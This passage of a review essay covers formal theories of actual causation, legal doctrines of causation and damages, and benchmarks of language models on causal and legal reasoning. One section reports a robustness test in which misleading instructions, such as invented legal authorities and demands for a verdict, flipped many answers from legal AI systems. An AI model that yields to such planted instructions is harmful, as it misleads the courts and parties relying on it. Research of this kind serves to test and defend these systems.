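| Smoking, if a predisposition explains both | No | Yes | No | No |
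| Bush's shot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dlugash's shot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Parents' refusal of treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver's failure to brake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defective brakes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Soldier's shot | No | No | No | Yes |

The car accident is another case of preemption, but here the preempting cause is an omission. The brakes would have failed if the driver had pressed the pedal, but the driver never did. With "the brakes fail" frozen at false, not pressing the pedal counts as an actual cause.

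Stepwise NESS gives the wrong answer only in the soldier case. The prisoner dies whatever the soldier decides, so the equations alone guarantee the death, and no fact can be a necessary part of a sufficient set. The interventionist version handles this case, but it wrongly counts Dlugash's shot and the defective brakes as causes.

Liepiņa and colleagues conclude that no definition gives the intuitively right answer every time, and recommend choosing a method to suit the case. This is risky advice for a court, because a lawyer could choose whichever test gives the answer they want. It may also be unnecessary. Liepiņa and colleagues count the asbestos case against the modified definition because no single company is a cause under it. But each company is part of a cause, which Halpern regards as close to the everyday meaning of "cause". If being part of a cause is enough, the modified definition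 gives the answer they consider right for every row of the table.

### The choice of variables

Small changes to the model can reverse the answer from a definition of this kind. If the equations for Geller's death left out who killed him and included only "Bush shoots or Dlugash shoots", preemption would become overdetermination, and Dlugash's shot would be part of a cause. Halpern accepts that the bottle example needs extra variables for the same reason.

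Defenders of the definition can reply that whose bullets killed Geller is a relevant fact missing from the smaller model, and that a court should include it in the model if the court considers it important.

This reply is less convincing for the soldier. If he refuses and the sergeant shoots, Liepiņa and colleagues find that the refusal counts as an actual cause of the death, because their model separates shooting from hitting. An analyst can keep "the soldier hits the prisoner" fixed as false and imagine that the soldier shoots. The sergeant then doesn't shoot, the soldier's bullet misses, and the prisoner lives. Without the variables for hitting, a shot simply kills, and the refusal is no longer a cause. Both models describe the same undisputed events, so evidence can't determine which one to use.

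Halpern doesn't claim to have proved that the definition is correct, and doubts that anyone could argue convincingly that it is. He judges it by whether it is useful. This standard is reasonable, but it means that an unexpected answer may be a reason to reconsider the model rather than a discovery about the case.

### What is normal

Another objection is that causes depend partly on norms, which the equations leave out. In the leukaemia case, the equations could treat a stranger's silence exactly like the parents' refusal, since either person could have prevented the death. Most people would name only the parents as a cause. Halpern concluded in 2008 that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and added a ranking of how normal different situations are. An imagined alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Parents normally accept treatment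 that doctors strongly recommend, while strangers don't normally intervene, so the refusal still counts as a cause and the silence doesn't.

The ranking requires a judgment about which norms apply. The refusal to shoot is abnormal if soldiers normally obey orders, but the order is abnormal if soldiers normally don't kill prisoners. Wright prefers to keep such judgments out of causation, and Liepiņa and colleagues follow him. They treat causation as a question of fact and leave normality and foreseeability to later stages of a legal argument. This produces a longer list of causes, many of them trivial, but that seems worth accepting in court because it stops moral judgments from passing as factual ones.

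Urbaniak and colleagues take a middle course by giving each cause a score. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another, the match falls two hundred feet away but grazes the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs burning into the petrol station and starts a fire there. The match is an actual cause of both fires. Their method can give less weight to unusual circumstances like the squirrel, so the match gets a lower score for the second fire. How to divide responsibility between several causes is a separate problem.

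### The cost of checking

Finding actual causes can take a great deal of computation, because an analyst may have to try every set of variables to freeze, and the number of sets doubles with each new variable. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, note that checking a single suspected cause under the modified definition is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which no known method is fast in every case. Checking one under the original definition is even harder.

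This hardly matters for the legal examples. The largest of the six models has eight variables, and the program answered every question about actual causes in less than half a second on a laptop. The slowest NESS question took nearly ten seconds.

Larger models need better methods. Woydt and colleagues start from the outcome that didn't happen, such as an unbroken bottle, and work backwards through the equations to find every combination of values that would have produced it. They then test a suspected cause by looking it up instead of trying each alternative value. They proved that their algorithm finds every actual cause and nothing else. In the worst case, each variable upstream of the outcome can be part of the cause, frozen, or left alone, so 14 such variables allow about 4.8 million combinations. The algorithm skips many of these by testing small sets first and ignoring any larger set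 that contains a confirmed cause. It was practical on randomly generated models with up to 15 variables.

Urbaniak and colleagues go further by giving up the exhaustive search. The modified definition requires only that some set of frozen variables reveal that the outcome depends on the suspected cause. Their method samples sets at random and estimates how often and how strongly they reveal this dependence. They proved that, under certain conditions, the resulting score is above zero exactly when the suspected cause is an actual cause. However, random sampling can miss a dependence that only one rare set reveals, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as a full search. The method also needs a complete probabilistic model of the case.

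### How well do language models judge causes?

When nobody has written equations for a case, a language model can judge the cause directly from the story. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* with HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 short stories, each followed by a yes-or-no question about what caused the outcome.

In one story, Janet forgets to oil a factory machine, which is her job. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and knows how to oil it, but does nothing. The machine breaks down. The benchmark's correct answer is that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown, which agrees with both the but-for test and the modified definition. Kate would not necessarily be liable, since oiling the machine wasn't her responsibility.

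The first 133 stories came from an older benchmark, which took its answers from experiments in which people judged the same stories. Zhang and colleagues added 30 more by asking about a different event in an existing story. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of these 163 stories six times each, changing the setting but keeping the logic and the answer. A model that always answered "yes" would score 53.8%.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models answered directly and when they used HCR-Reasoner, a method that Zhang and colleagues designed.

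| Model | Direct answer | HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 67.5 |

The two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, did worst when they answered directly and were barely better than always saying yes. Asking the other models to think step by step made no consistent difference. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

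People found the questions hard too. Four participants answered 100 of them and scored between 60% and 69%. Their scores were low partly because the answer counted as correct is the one most people gave in the original experiments, even when they split almost evenly. A person in the minority on a 51–49 question is marked wrong without having made a clear mistake. A model can therefore beat the average person by predicting the majority view, without understanding causes any better.

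In HCR-Reasoner, the model lists the events and their order, then judges whether each was necessary, sufficient or an actual cause under the modified definition, and whether it was intentional or broke a norm. A fixed set of rules turns these judgments into an answer. For example, if several events were each sufficient and happened at different times, the earliest is the cause. If the outcome needed several events together, an event counts as a cause if it was intentional or broke a norm.

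Most of the improvement in the closed models came from the rules. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the intermediate judgments but produced the final answer without the rules, it scored 60.9%, lower than when it answered directly. With the rules, it scored 70.5%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but the rules did not improve Qwen2.5-72B's score.

The rules had an advantage on this benchmark because Zhang and colleagues had checked that, given the annotated facts of each rewritten story, the rules always produced the benchmark's answer. A model that reproduced the annotations would therefore get those stories right. The researchers also ran no new experiment to find out what most people think of the 930 rewritten stories, although they reviewed a sample of 310 by hand and found problems with only two. The older benchmark gives fairer evidence because people had judged its stories directly. On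 its 141 questions about causes, GPT-4 improved from 62.5% to 74.6% with HCR-Reasoner.

Models with higher scores didn't always reason as intended. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each intermediate judgment affected accuracy. GPT-4, which scored highest, relied heavily on whether an event was necessary and little on whether it was an actual cause. This is close to applying the but-for test, which fails in cases of preemption.

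Zhang and colleagues conclude that identifying actual causes takes a formal reasoning component as well as a language model. The program from Liepiņa and colleagues could be that component, but the language model would still have to turn the story into equations. In the Dlugash case, nobody knew whether Geller was still alive when Dlugash shot him, so the model would have to identify that uncertainty and write more than one set of equations.

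## What the law asks beyond factual causation

Finding a factual cause rarely settles a lawsuit. The court also has to decide whether the law should count that cause, whether the claimant has proved it, and how much money would make up for the harm. An AI system can do well on one of these decisions and still get the others wrong.

### Causes the law disregards

Every injury has a great many but-for causes. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. Twenty years later the child, now a pilot, crashes a plane with a passenger aboard. The crash would not have happened without the couple's decision, but no court would hold them liable for it. Lawyers call the limit that excludes such causes "proximate cause" or "scope of liability". Gold and colleagues treat it as a normative question that science can't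 settle.

*From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and Sartor, 2026) describes a program that applies limits of this kind. One module uses a version of the NESS test to find the factual causes of a harm. Another treats each one as legally relevant unless a defence applies. The three main defences, like the NESS test, come from Richard Wright.

A defendant can argue that the victim is no worse off because the harm would have happened even without any wrongdoing. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire that the railway had negligently started merged with another fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court said that the railway would escape liability if it proved that the other fire had a natural origin. The program's output favors the railway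 only because Pisano and colleagues enter the other fire as innocent. Under the court's rule, the railway should be liable if the other fire's origin is unknown, because the railway had to prove that the origin was natural.

Their formal rule for this defence is also too broad. It applies whenever the harm has another factual cause that wasn't wrongful, and nearly every harm does. A pedestrian's innocent decision to cross the road is a factual cause of the broken leg, so the rule would excuse the speeding driver. Their description of the defence in words suggests a better test, which removes all the wrongful conduct from the model and checks whether the harm still happens.

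The defence of superseding cause applies when an event after the defendant's wrong was also a but-for cause of the harm and was highly unexpected. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol into the streets. Three hours later a man called Duerr dropped or threw a match, and the vapour exploded, injuring the plaintiff. The court held that if Duerr had acted deliberately and maliciously, his act would have been so extraordinary that the railway would not be liable.

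The remaining defence covers harm outside the risk that made the conduct wrongful. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), the plaintiff was driving faster than the local limit of eight miles an hour when a tree fell on the car. The borough argued that the speeding had brought the plaintiff under the tree at the moment it fell. This was true, but the court considered it a coincidence. Speeding is dangerous because drivers lose control or can't stop in time, and a falling tree is unrelated to either risk.

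The same reasoning applies to the speeding car that hit the pedestrian. If the car had kept to the limit for the last mile, it would have arrived after the pedestrian had crossed, so speeding is a but-for cause of the injury through timing alone. A court applying the *Berry* rule would disregard the timing and ask whether a car at the legal speed could have stopped, or would have hit the pedestrian less hard.

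Defences can have exceptions. In the program, unforeseeable harm normally doesn't count, but it does if it came about through a foreseeable risk. Under a related rule, defendants must take their victims as they find them, so someone who punches a haemophiliac may be liable for the death, even though the same punch would only have bruised most people. Pisano and colleagues add a defence for omissions where the law imposed no duty to act. This distinguishes the parents who refused their child's leukaemia treatment from a stranger who never tried to change their minds.

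### Why a causal score isn't enough

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed an alternative, a numerical "degree of responsibility" that measures how much each of several causes contributed to an outcome. Pisano and colleagues accept that such a measure could help divide liability, but argue that it doesn't determine whether a cause is legally relevant.

*Kingston* supports the view that liability depends on more than how much each cause contributed to the harm. The two fires contributed equally to the damage, so a score based only on what they did would be the same whether lightning or a careless neighbour had started the second one. But the railway would be liable only in the second case.

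A score can reflect norms and expectations. The one from Urbaniak and colleagues, for example, gives less weight to an unusual event like a burning squirrel, and a malicious match could lower the railway's score in the same way. But the court would still need a cut-off, and the parties couldn't learn from a low number which fact to dispute or who had to prove it. They can see from a rule and its exceptions that the case depends on Duerr's motive. If new evidence shows that the match was an accident, the defence fails and the original presumption returns, and nothing else needs to be recalculated.

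Legal systems also differ on the exceptions. Italian criminal courts often require that the harm be a normal or at least probable consequence of the act. Pisano and colleagues can switch to that approach by changing one rule, without altering the part of the program that finds factual causes.

However, the program is better at showing what follows from judgments than at making them, and it leaves the hardest ones to its users. Someone has to enter that the match was unexpected, or that the falling tree was not among the dangers of speeding, and lawyers would spend most of their time arguing about these points.

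### Three cases in a thousand

A court may know which causes would count but not whether one of them produced the harm. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 people exposed to a chemical develop a disease, compared with 1 in 1,000 people who weren't exposed. If an exposed worker has the disease, the court must decide whether the chemical caused it.

The court needs the same probability of necessity, or PN, as in the earlier treatment examples: here, the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as

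PN = P(Y<sub>x′</sub> = false | X = true, Y = true)

where X is exposure, Y is the disease and Y<sub>x′</sub> is whether the disease would have occurred without exposure.

Let p<sub>1</sub> be the risk with exposure and p<sub>0</sub> the risk without it. If there is no confounding, meaning that the exposed and unexposed groups would have had the same risk under the same conditions, the bounds are

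max(0, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) / p<sub>1</sub> ≤ PN ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, 1 − p<sub>0</sub>) / p<sub>1</sub>

For the chemical, the lower bound is (0.003 − 0.001)/0.003, or 2/3, and the upper bound is 1. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are the narrowest possible without further assumptions.

An example with 1,000 workers shows why. Three would fall ill if everyone were exposed, and one would fall ill if nobody were. If that one worker is among the three, the chemical caused the other two cases, or 2/3 of the total. But the chemical might protect that worker, in which case it caused all three illnesses among the exposed. If exposure never prevents the disease, the second possibility is ruled out and PN is exactly 2/3. This is the monotonicity assumption again, which epidemiologists call "no prevention".

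Either way, a court could find that the chemical more likely than not caused the worker's disease. But the calculation assumes that the worker was exposed, and old employment records may leave that uncertain. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) accounts for this by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability of exposure given that the person fell ill. If PN is exactly 2/3 and there is a 70% chance that the worker was exposed, the product is about 47%, and the claim fails.

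### Does the risk have to double?

The ratio p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub> is the relative risk (RR). Without confounding, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, so it exceeds 50% whenever RR exceeds 2. Many courts have turned this into a rule. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) report in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* that in 2004 a federal court in California required a doubling of the risk before accepting that silicone implants had caused a particular plaintiff's breast cancer. Strictly speaking, the risk has to *more* than double, because an RR of exactly 2 guarantees only that PN is at least 50%.

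A relative risk above 2 is good evidence for the claimant if the study is sound and the claimant resembles the people in it. The trouble comes when courts treat a lower figure as proof that exposure was not the cause. The formula gives a minimum, and the true probability may be much higher. Zhang and colleagues show this with an invented trial of two equally large groups:

| | Risk if exposed | Risk if not exposed |
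|---|---|---|
| First group | 40% | 10% |
| Second group | 10% | 80% |
| Everyone | 25% | 45% |

Exposure appears to protect people overall, with a relative risk of 5/9. But in the first group, exposure accounts for at least 30 of every 40 cases among exposed people, so PN is at least 75% for a claimant from that group. PN is at least 60% across all exposed people who fell ill. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would dismiss claims that are probably justified.

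The choice of comparison group often matters in real cases too, though they are rarely so extreme. Laleng and Feeny (2022), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, imagine a healthy 30-year-old, Donna, who develops a blood clot in the leg after an 11½-hour flight. Her insurance excludes clots caused by long-haul flights. A published review puts the relative risk at 1.7, which gives a minimum PN of 41%. Under a strict doubling rule, the insurer would have to pay.

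But Donna has none of the known risk factors for clots. Suppose that a flight raises the average person's risk from 10 in a million to 17, and that half of the original 10 comes from risk factors that Donna lacks. If the flight adds the same 7 in a million for everyone, Donna's risk rises from 5 to 12, and the minimum PN becomes 58%. If it instead multiplies everyone's risk by 1.7, the minimum stays at 41%. A single average figure can't show which assumption is right. Laleng and Feeny reject any fixed threshold, and this example supports their view.

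Relative risk can also miss harm when an exposure only makes an outcome happen sooner. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count such an exposure as a cause. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the problem with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. In one pair, both twins die during the study, but the exposed twin dies first. In the other pair, both survive. Half of each group has died, so the relative risk is 1, although the exposure shortened a life.

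Confounding can mislead a court in either direction. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, a patient chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who were not given it, which suggests a PN of only 12.5% if the drug never saves anyone. The plaintiff also has records of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Among these patients, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died.

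The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. But 28 deaths had already occurred among the non-users, so none of the users would have died without it. The drug must have killed both of the users who died, and PN is 100%. Combining the two sources gives a lower bound of

(P(Y) − P(Y<sub>x′</sub>)) / P(X, Y)

which here is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. This is an elegant demonstration that records of free choices can add information to a trial. It is also very fragile. With just one more death among the trial's untreated patients, the lower bound would fall from 100% to zero. Tian and Pearl describe the numbers as contrived and exclude sampling error, which no court could do.

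English judges have not agreed on whether doubling the risk is enough to prove causation. Laleng and Feeny quote Lady Justice Smith's statement in 2009 that a claimant can prove causation by showing that wrongful exposure at least doubled the risk from other causes. In the same case two years later, Lord Rodger wrote in the Supreme Court that courts should not follow this guidance. Other Supreme Court judges took different views, and none of these remarks was binding. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence still argued that a multiple sclerosis claim had to fail as a matter of law unless exposure had more than doubled the risk.

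*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, takes a better approach by treating the probability of causation calculated from relative risk as a lower bound to weigh alongside all the other evidence. A strict threshold also has the odd effect of fully compensating every sick worker at a relative risk of 2.1 and none at 1.9, even if the exposure caused 52% of the cases in the first group and 47% in the second.

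### Whose asbestos was it?

Sometimes the claimant can prove that somebody's wrongdoing caused the harm, but not whose. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), employees had worked for more than one employer at different times. The employers had breached their duty to protect them from asbestos dust, and the employees developed mesothelioma, a cancer nearly always due to asbestos. According to the House of Lords report of the case, a single fibre was as likely to have triggered the disease as many fibres were. Nobody could establish which employment had caused it.

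Suppose a worker breathed in the same amount of asbestos dust at each of two firms, and a single fibre triggered the disease. The probability that the fibre came from each firm is 50%, which is not *more* likely than not. The worker would lose against both firms, although one of them certainly caused the disease. A worker exposed to asbestos by more employers would find it even harder to win against any of them.

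The House of Lords allowed the claims in *Fairchild*. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Hoffmann said that the decision let a worker in this position sue any of those responsible for the exposure. It was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk of the disease. *Barker* limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament soon made each one liable for the full loss in mesothelioma cases. Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court later described *Fairchild* as a special rule arising from unusual features of the disease.

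*Fairchild* is also the English asbestos case that Liepiņa and colleagues modelled, and Pisano and colleagues use the same model. In it, exposure at any two of three companies is enough to cause the cancer. This makes the case one of overdetermination and removes its main difficulty, which was that the judges did not know how many fibres the disease needed or where they had come from. The judges therefore couldn't have written the model's equations, and a program that supplied them would produce a confident finding about every employer without the evidence to support it.

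The judges instead asked whether an employer had increased the risk, which they could determine from the evidence even though they could not tell what would have happened without that employer. This was a decision about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, and they would have had to make it however good their causal reasoning was.

### When the court presumes the cause

Lawmakers can also decide in advance who loses if causation is too hard to prove. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) does this for defective products, including software and AI systems. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) gives the start date as 9 December 2026. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

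Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But a court must presume the causal link if the claimant has proved the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it. A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions (Chambers, *The new product liability directive*).

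According to the National Law Review, the product is separately presumed defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

Suppose a software update lets a heating controller exceed a mandatory temperature limit, and the house burns down. Because this breaks a safety rule, the court presumes that the controller was defective. Fire is a typical result of overheating, so the court also presumes that the defect caused the fire. The manufacturer could still win by proving that faulty wiring in another room started it. If nobody can tell where the fire began, the manufacturer loses, whereas the homeowner would have lost under the ordinary burden of proof.

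The EU's courts were already moving in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 judgment that allowed national courts to use serious, specific and consistent evidence to infer that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus.

### The world without the wrong

Once a defendant is found liable, the court has to calculate the loss. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), part of a manual for American judges, describes the standard method. An expert estimates what the plaintiff's economic position would have been in a "but-for world" without the harmful act, then subtracts the plaintiff's actual position.

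In the but-for world, the defendant still acts, but lawfully. For example, a speeding driver makes the same trip at 25 miles an hour. Everything else stays the same, except for the reasonably foreseeable economic consequences of the change. What counts as foreseeable is a legal question, so an economist may have to rely on lawyers for the answer.

Suppose a contractor's AI agent wrongly deletes an online shop's customer records. The shop had been taking 1,000 orders a week at $50 each, and each order cost it $30 in goods and postage. For the next ten weeks it takes only 400 a week. It has lost 6,000 orders and $300,000 in revenue but avoided $180,000 in costs, so its lost profit is $120,000. Rent and salaries don't reduce this figure, because the shop had to pay them anyway.

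The calculation assumes that sales would otherwise have stayed at 1,000 a week. If a new competitor would have taken 200 orders a week from the sixth week onwards, the shop lost only 400 a week in the second half of the period. The total loss is then 5,000 orders, or $100,000 in profit. An expert who only compared sales before and after the deletion would wrongly charge the contractor for the orders lost to the competitor too.

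The type of claim can also change the but-for world. Suppose the contractor had promised improvements that would have brought in another 100 orders a week. Expectation damages, the usual measure for a broken contract, compare what happened with a world where the contractor kept the promise, so the loss goes back up to $120,000. Reliance damages, which are more common outside contract, put the shop where it would have been without the contractor's conduct, so the figure stays at $100,000. More evidence about sales could not settle which measure applies. Both figures leave out the contractor's fee.

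Courts can reject a damages calculation that removes more than the defendant's wrongful conduct from the but-for world. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), the US Supreme Court faulted a damages model because it included losses that were not caused by the conduct for which the defendant could be liable. In the shop's case, if a lawful price rise had driven away some customers during the ten weeks, the expert would have to keep it in the but-for world.

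Simple subtraction fails when harm is overdetermined. If two companies negligently start fires and either fire alone would have destroyed a warehouse, each company could claim that it caused no loss. To avoid this, the court has to remove both fires from the but-for world, as in the corrected version of the no-worse-off test.

### What a system has to be able to do

To assess legal relevance, a system has to distinguish rules from their exceptions, record who must prove each one, and withdraw a conclusion when a new fact triggers a defence. It also has to know which country's rules apply. A language model could help find relevant facts, such as evidence of Duerr's motive, but it should present any conclusion that an event was "unexpected" or "foreseeable" as a judgment for a court to review.

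To handle questions of proof, a system must be able to report a range and state the assumptions behind it. For the chemical, its output should be "at least 2/3, if there is no confounding", not "67%". It must also detect when the evidence can't identify the cause, as in *Fairchild*, and then apply the relevant burden of proof or presumption without inventing a mechanism.

Damages depend on amounts over time, so a yes-or-no judgment about causation can't determine them. The system has to replace the wrongful act with a specific lawful one, work out the effects week by week, and keep unrelated events like the new competitor in place. It should also be able to rerun the calculation under each side's assumptions, because the parties often agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what the defendant should have done.

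## Whether legal AI systems respond to the facts that matter

Lawyers call a fact material if changing it would properly change the legal result. To test whether an AI system can tell material facts from the rest, researchers edit a case file and have the system decide the case again. Its answer should change if the edit changed a material fact and stay the same otherwise.

### One assault, two questions

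*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which two defendants, renamed Andy and Bob, deceived a third person, Charlie, and the three argued. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit Charlie, causing a slight injury. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died.

Factual causation depends on questions such as what would have happened if Andy hadn't had an axe. Charlie might not have run, Bob might never have got close enough to use the shovel, and Charlie might have lived. Answering the question requires working out from the evidence how all three would have behaved.

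A different question is how a court would decide the charge against Andy if an editor deleted the words "with an axe" from the file. The editor changes no other facts, so Andy still bites Charlie and Bob still kills Charlie. The court only has to decide whether a chase and a bite that caused a slight injury amount to assault. This tests whether a system can apply a rule to stated facts, which it could do well even if it were poor at reconstructing events.

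Lawyers and judges often ask how a case would change if its facts were different. A judge may test a proposed rule with a hypothetical, for example by asking whether Andy would still be guilty if Charlie had attacked first. Lawyers also distinguish precedents, which means arguing that an earlier decision doesn't govern the present case because the two differ in a material way. If a court once convicted someone who had chased and bitten a neighbour, Andy's lawyer could try to distinguish that case by showing that Charlie struck first. Pointing out that the earlier attack happened in the evening wouldn't help, because the time of day isn't material.

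When the rule comes from a statute, researchers can often work out in advance whether an edit to the facts should change the result. This is harder when the rule comes from precedent, because the parties often disagree about which differences between cases are material.

### Bob's shovel and Andy's verdict

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested whether words about Bob affected a model's verdict on Andy. They hid ten phrases from the model in all 1,024 possible combinations and recorded how strongly it favoured "assault" each time. They then calculated how much each phrase or group of phrases contributed to the verdict. Legal experts marked which phrases were relevant to Andy.

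In SaulLM-7B, a small model trained on English legal texts, only 41.5% of the total effect counted as relevant. The phrase "with a shovel" raised the score for assault by 0.93, and "death" lowered it by 1.04. Both effects should have been zero, but they nearly cancelled out, and the model's verdict on Andy was still correct.

In this case, the experts labeled Bob's acts as irrelevant to Andy, which is questionable because Andy and Bob had deceived Charlie together. If they had also planned the attack together, the shovel would be material to Andy's case.

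In a robbery case, SaulLM's answer was "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a police officer, but "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. More than 80% of the total effect counted as relevant whether the victim was a judge or a volunteer, so the verdict had a mostly sensible basis in both cases, but changing one irrelevant word still changed it.

### Counting the right changes

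Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, test for both kinds of error, missing a material change and reacting to an immaterial one. If f(x) is the system's answer to a case x, and τ(x) is the edited case, they define two measures:

- *Invariance* is the share of immaterial edits for which f(τ(x)) = f(x).
- *Change alignment* is the share of material edits for which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x).

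The 8,000 paired cases come from templates for crimes under Chinese law, such as bribery, drug offences and traffic accidents. The descriptions are short, averaging about 135 Chinese characters, and the system has to list the articles of the Criminal Law that apply. In one pair, the edited version adds a go-between to a bribery case, a benefit in return for the bribe, and the suspect's voluntary surrender. The system should then add Article 67, which deals with surrender, to its list.

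The formula for change alignment counts any change of answer, even a wrong one. If an edit turns a theft into a fraud, a system that switches from theft to arson gets full credit. Another measure, statute correctness, avoids this flaw by counting an answer as correct only if it gives exactly the articles that apply after the edit. The appendix also defines change alignment differently, as an average score on the cases where the answer should change, so statute correctness is the safer figure to compare.

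The table compares GPT-5.2 with LexGuard, a system that Chen, Cai and colleagues built on top of it. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change alignment after a material edit | 74.3 | 83.5 |
| Exactly the right articles after a material edit | 69.1 | 77.0 |
| Same answer after a misleading instruction | 5.7 | 26.0 |
| Correct answers that a misleading instruction made wrong | 56.3 | 49.9 |

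The misleading instructions include invented legal authorities and demands for a particular verdict. Both systems performed poorly when given these instructions, although the test is strict. Four or five articles apply to a typical case in the two collections of real judgments used for LexGuard's published breakdown, and omitting one presumably counts as a different answer.

The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only cases that the system got right before the attack. In the breakdown, LexGuard was right beforehand in only 5–11% of cases, or about 25 in total. The only immaterial changes in these two rows are attacks, so the rows don't show how either system handles rewording or a change to the defendant's sex.

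### A solver with the wrong facts

LexGuard divides the work between language models and a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. First, language models translate the law into conditions about conduct, intent, harm, amounts and exceptions. Each rule has the form

ArticleGuard ∧ ClauseGuard ⇒ Penalty

which means that if a case meets the conditions of both the article and one of its clauses, a certain range of penalties applies. Two agents, one acting for the prosecution and one for the defence, then read the case and list the facts and the articles that might apply. The solver rejects any article whose conditions the listed facts don't meet. A material edit should change whether some condition holds. An immaterial one should make no difference, because the rules contain no condition about it.

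In the worked example, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. The solver starts with the most severe penalty rule and works down. It rejects the rules for larger quantities and for serious circumstances, and arrives at a sentence of up to three years.

In the same example, the agents misstated the facts. According to the case file, police arrested the man and he confessed, and his record consisted of administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. The agents wrote that he had surrendered and had previous convictions. The solver applied valid logic to these errors and confirmed both that he was a repeat offender, who must receive a heavier punishment, and that he could receive a lighter one for surrendering. Chen, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in reading the facts can carry through the whole process.

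Removing the solver lowered LexGuard's F1 score for identifying specific offences in a collection of real judgments from 79.0 to 61.0, below the 69.9 that GPT-5.2 achieved alone. But even with the solver, LexGuard had the most trouble with edits to a suspect's mental state or role, which are among the facts that matter most in criminal law. It scored 51.2% for the specific offence after those edits, compared with 80.9% after edits to conduct. These scores are rough, because the breakdown by type of edit covers only 296 of the 8,000 cases, and only 24 of those involved mental state or role.

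### Guilty in both versions

A system can also fail by convicting a defendant after the facts have been edited so that they no longer establish the charge. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called CAIL-MC, with 11,478 pairs of case descriptions covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. Each pair contains a case in which the facts establish the charge and a version in which one decisive condition has been changed so that they don't. The edit may remove an element of the offence, add a justification such as self-defence, or make the defendant too young to be criminally responsible.

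DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the altered versions. Two master's students in criminal law independently reviewed each pair, and a law professor settled their disagreements, which affected 12% of the candidates.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found the charge established in both versions of about 54% of the 1,147 development pairs. The simplest remedy is to make the model convict less readily, but this also overturns correct convictions. One earlier method adds an AI defence lawyer that challenges the case for guilt at each stage. With GLM-4-9B, another small model, this method reduced the rate of unsupported guilty verdicts to 8%, but the model then rejected 56% of the charges that the facts established.

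Correcting one verdict without changing the other is difficult because the two versions share most of their text. The model convicts if its score for "established" is higher than its score for "not established". Suppose the difference is 0.35 for the supported charge and 0.30 for the unsupported one. Lowering both differences by 0.4 corrects the second verdict but wrongly reverses the first.

Wang and colleagues' method, PROSE, is designed to lower the margin mainly where the facts don't support the charge. It uses pairs that the model already gets right to find how the model's internal activity differs between the two versions. It then makes a small permanent change to the model's weights that shifts the activity for wrongly decided cases in the same direction, while penalizing disruption to cases that were already correct. Among the test pairs where Qwen had returned guilty verdicts for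 both versions, PROSE corrected 85% of the unsupported verdicts and kept 91% of the supported ones. Both verdicts were right in 76% of these pairs.

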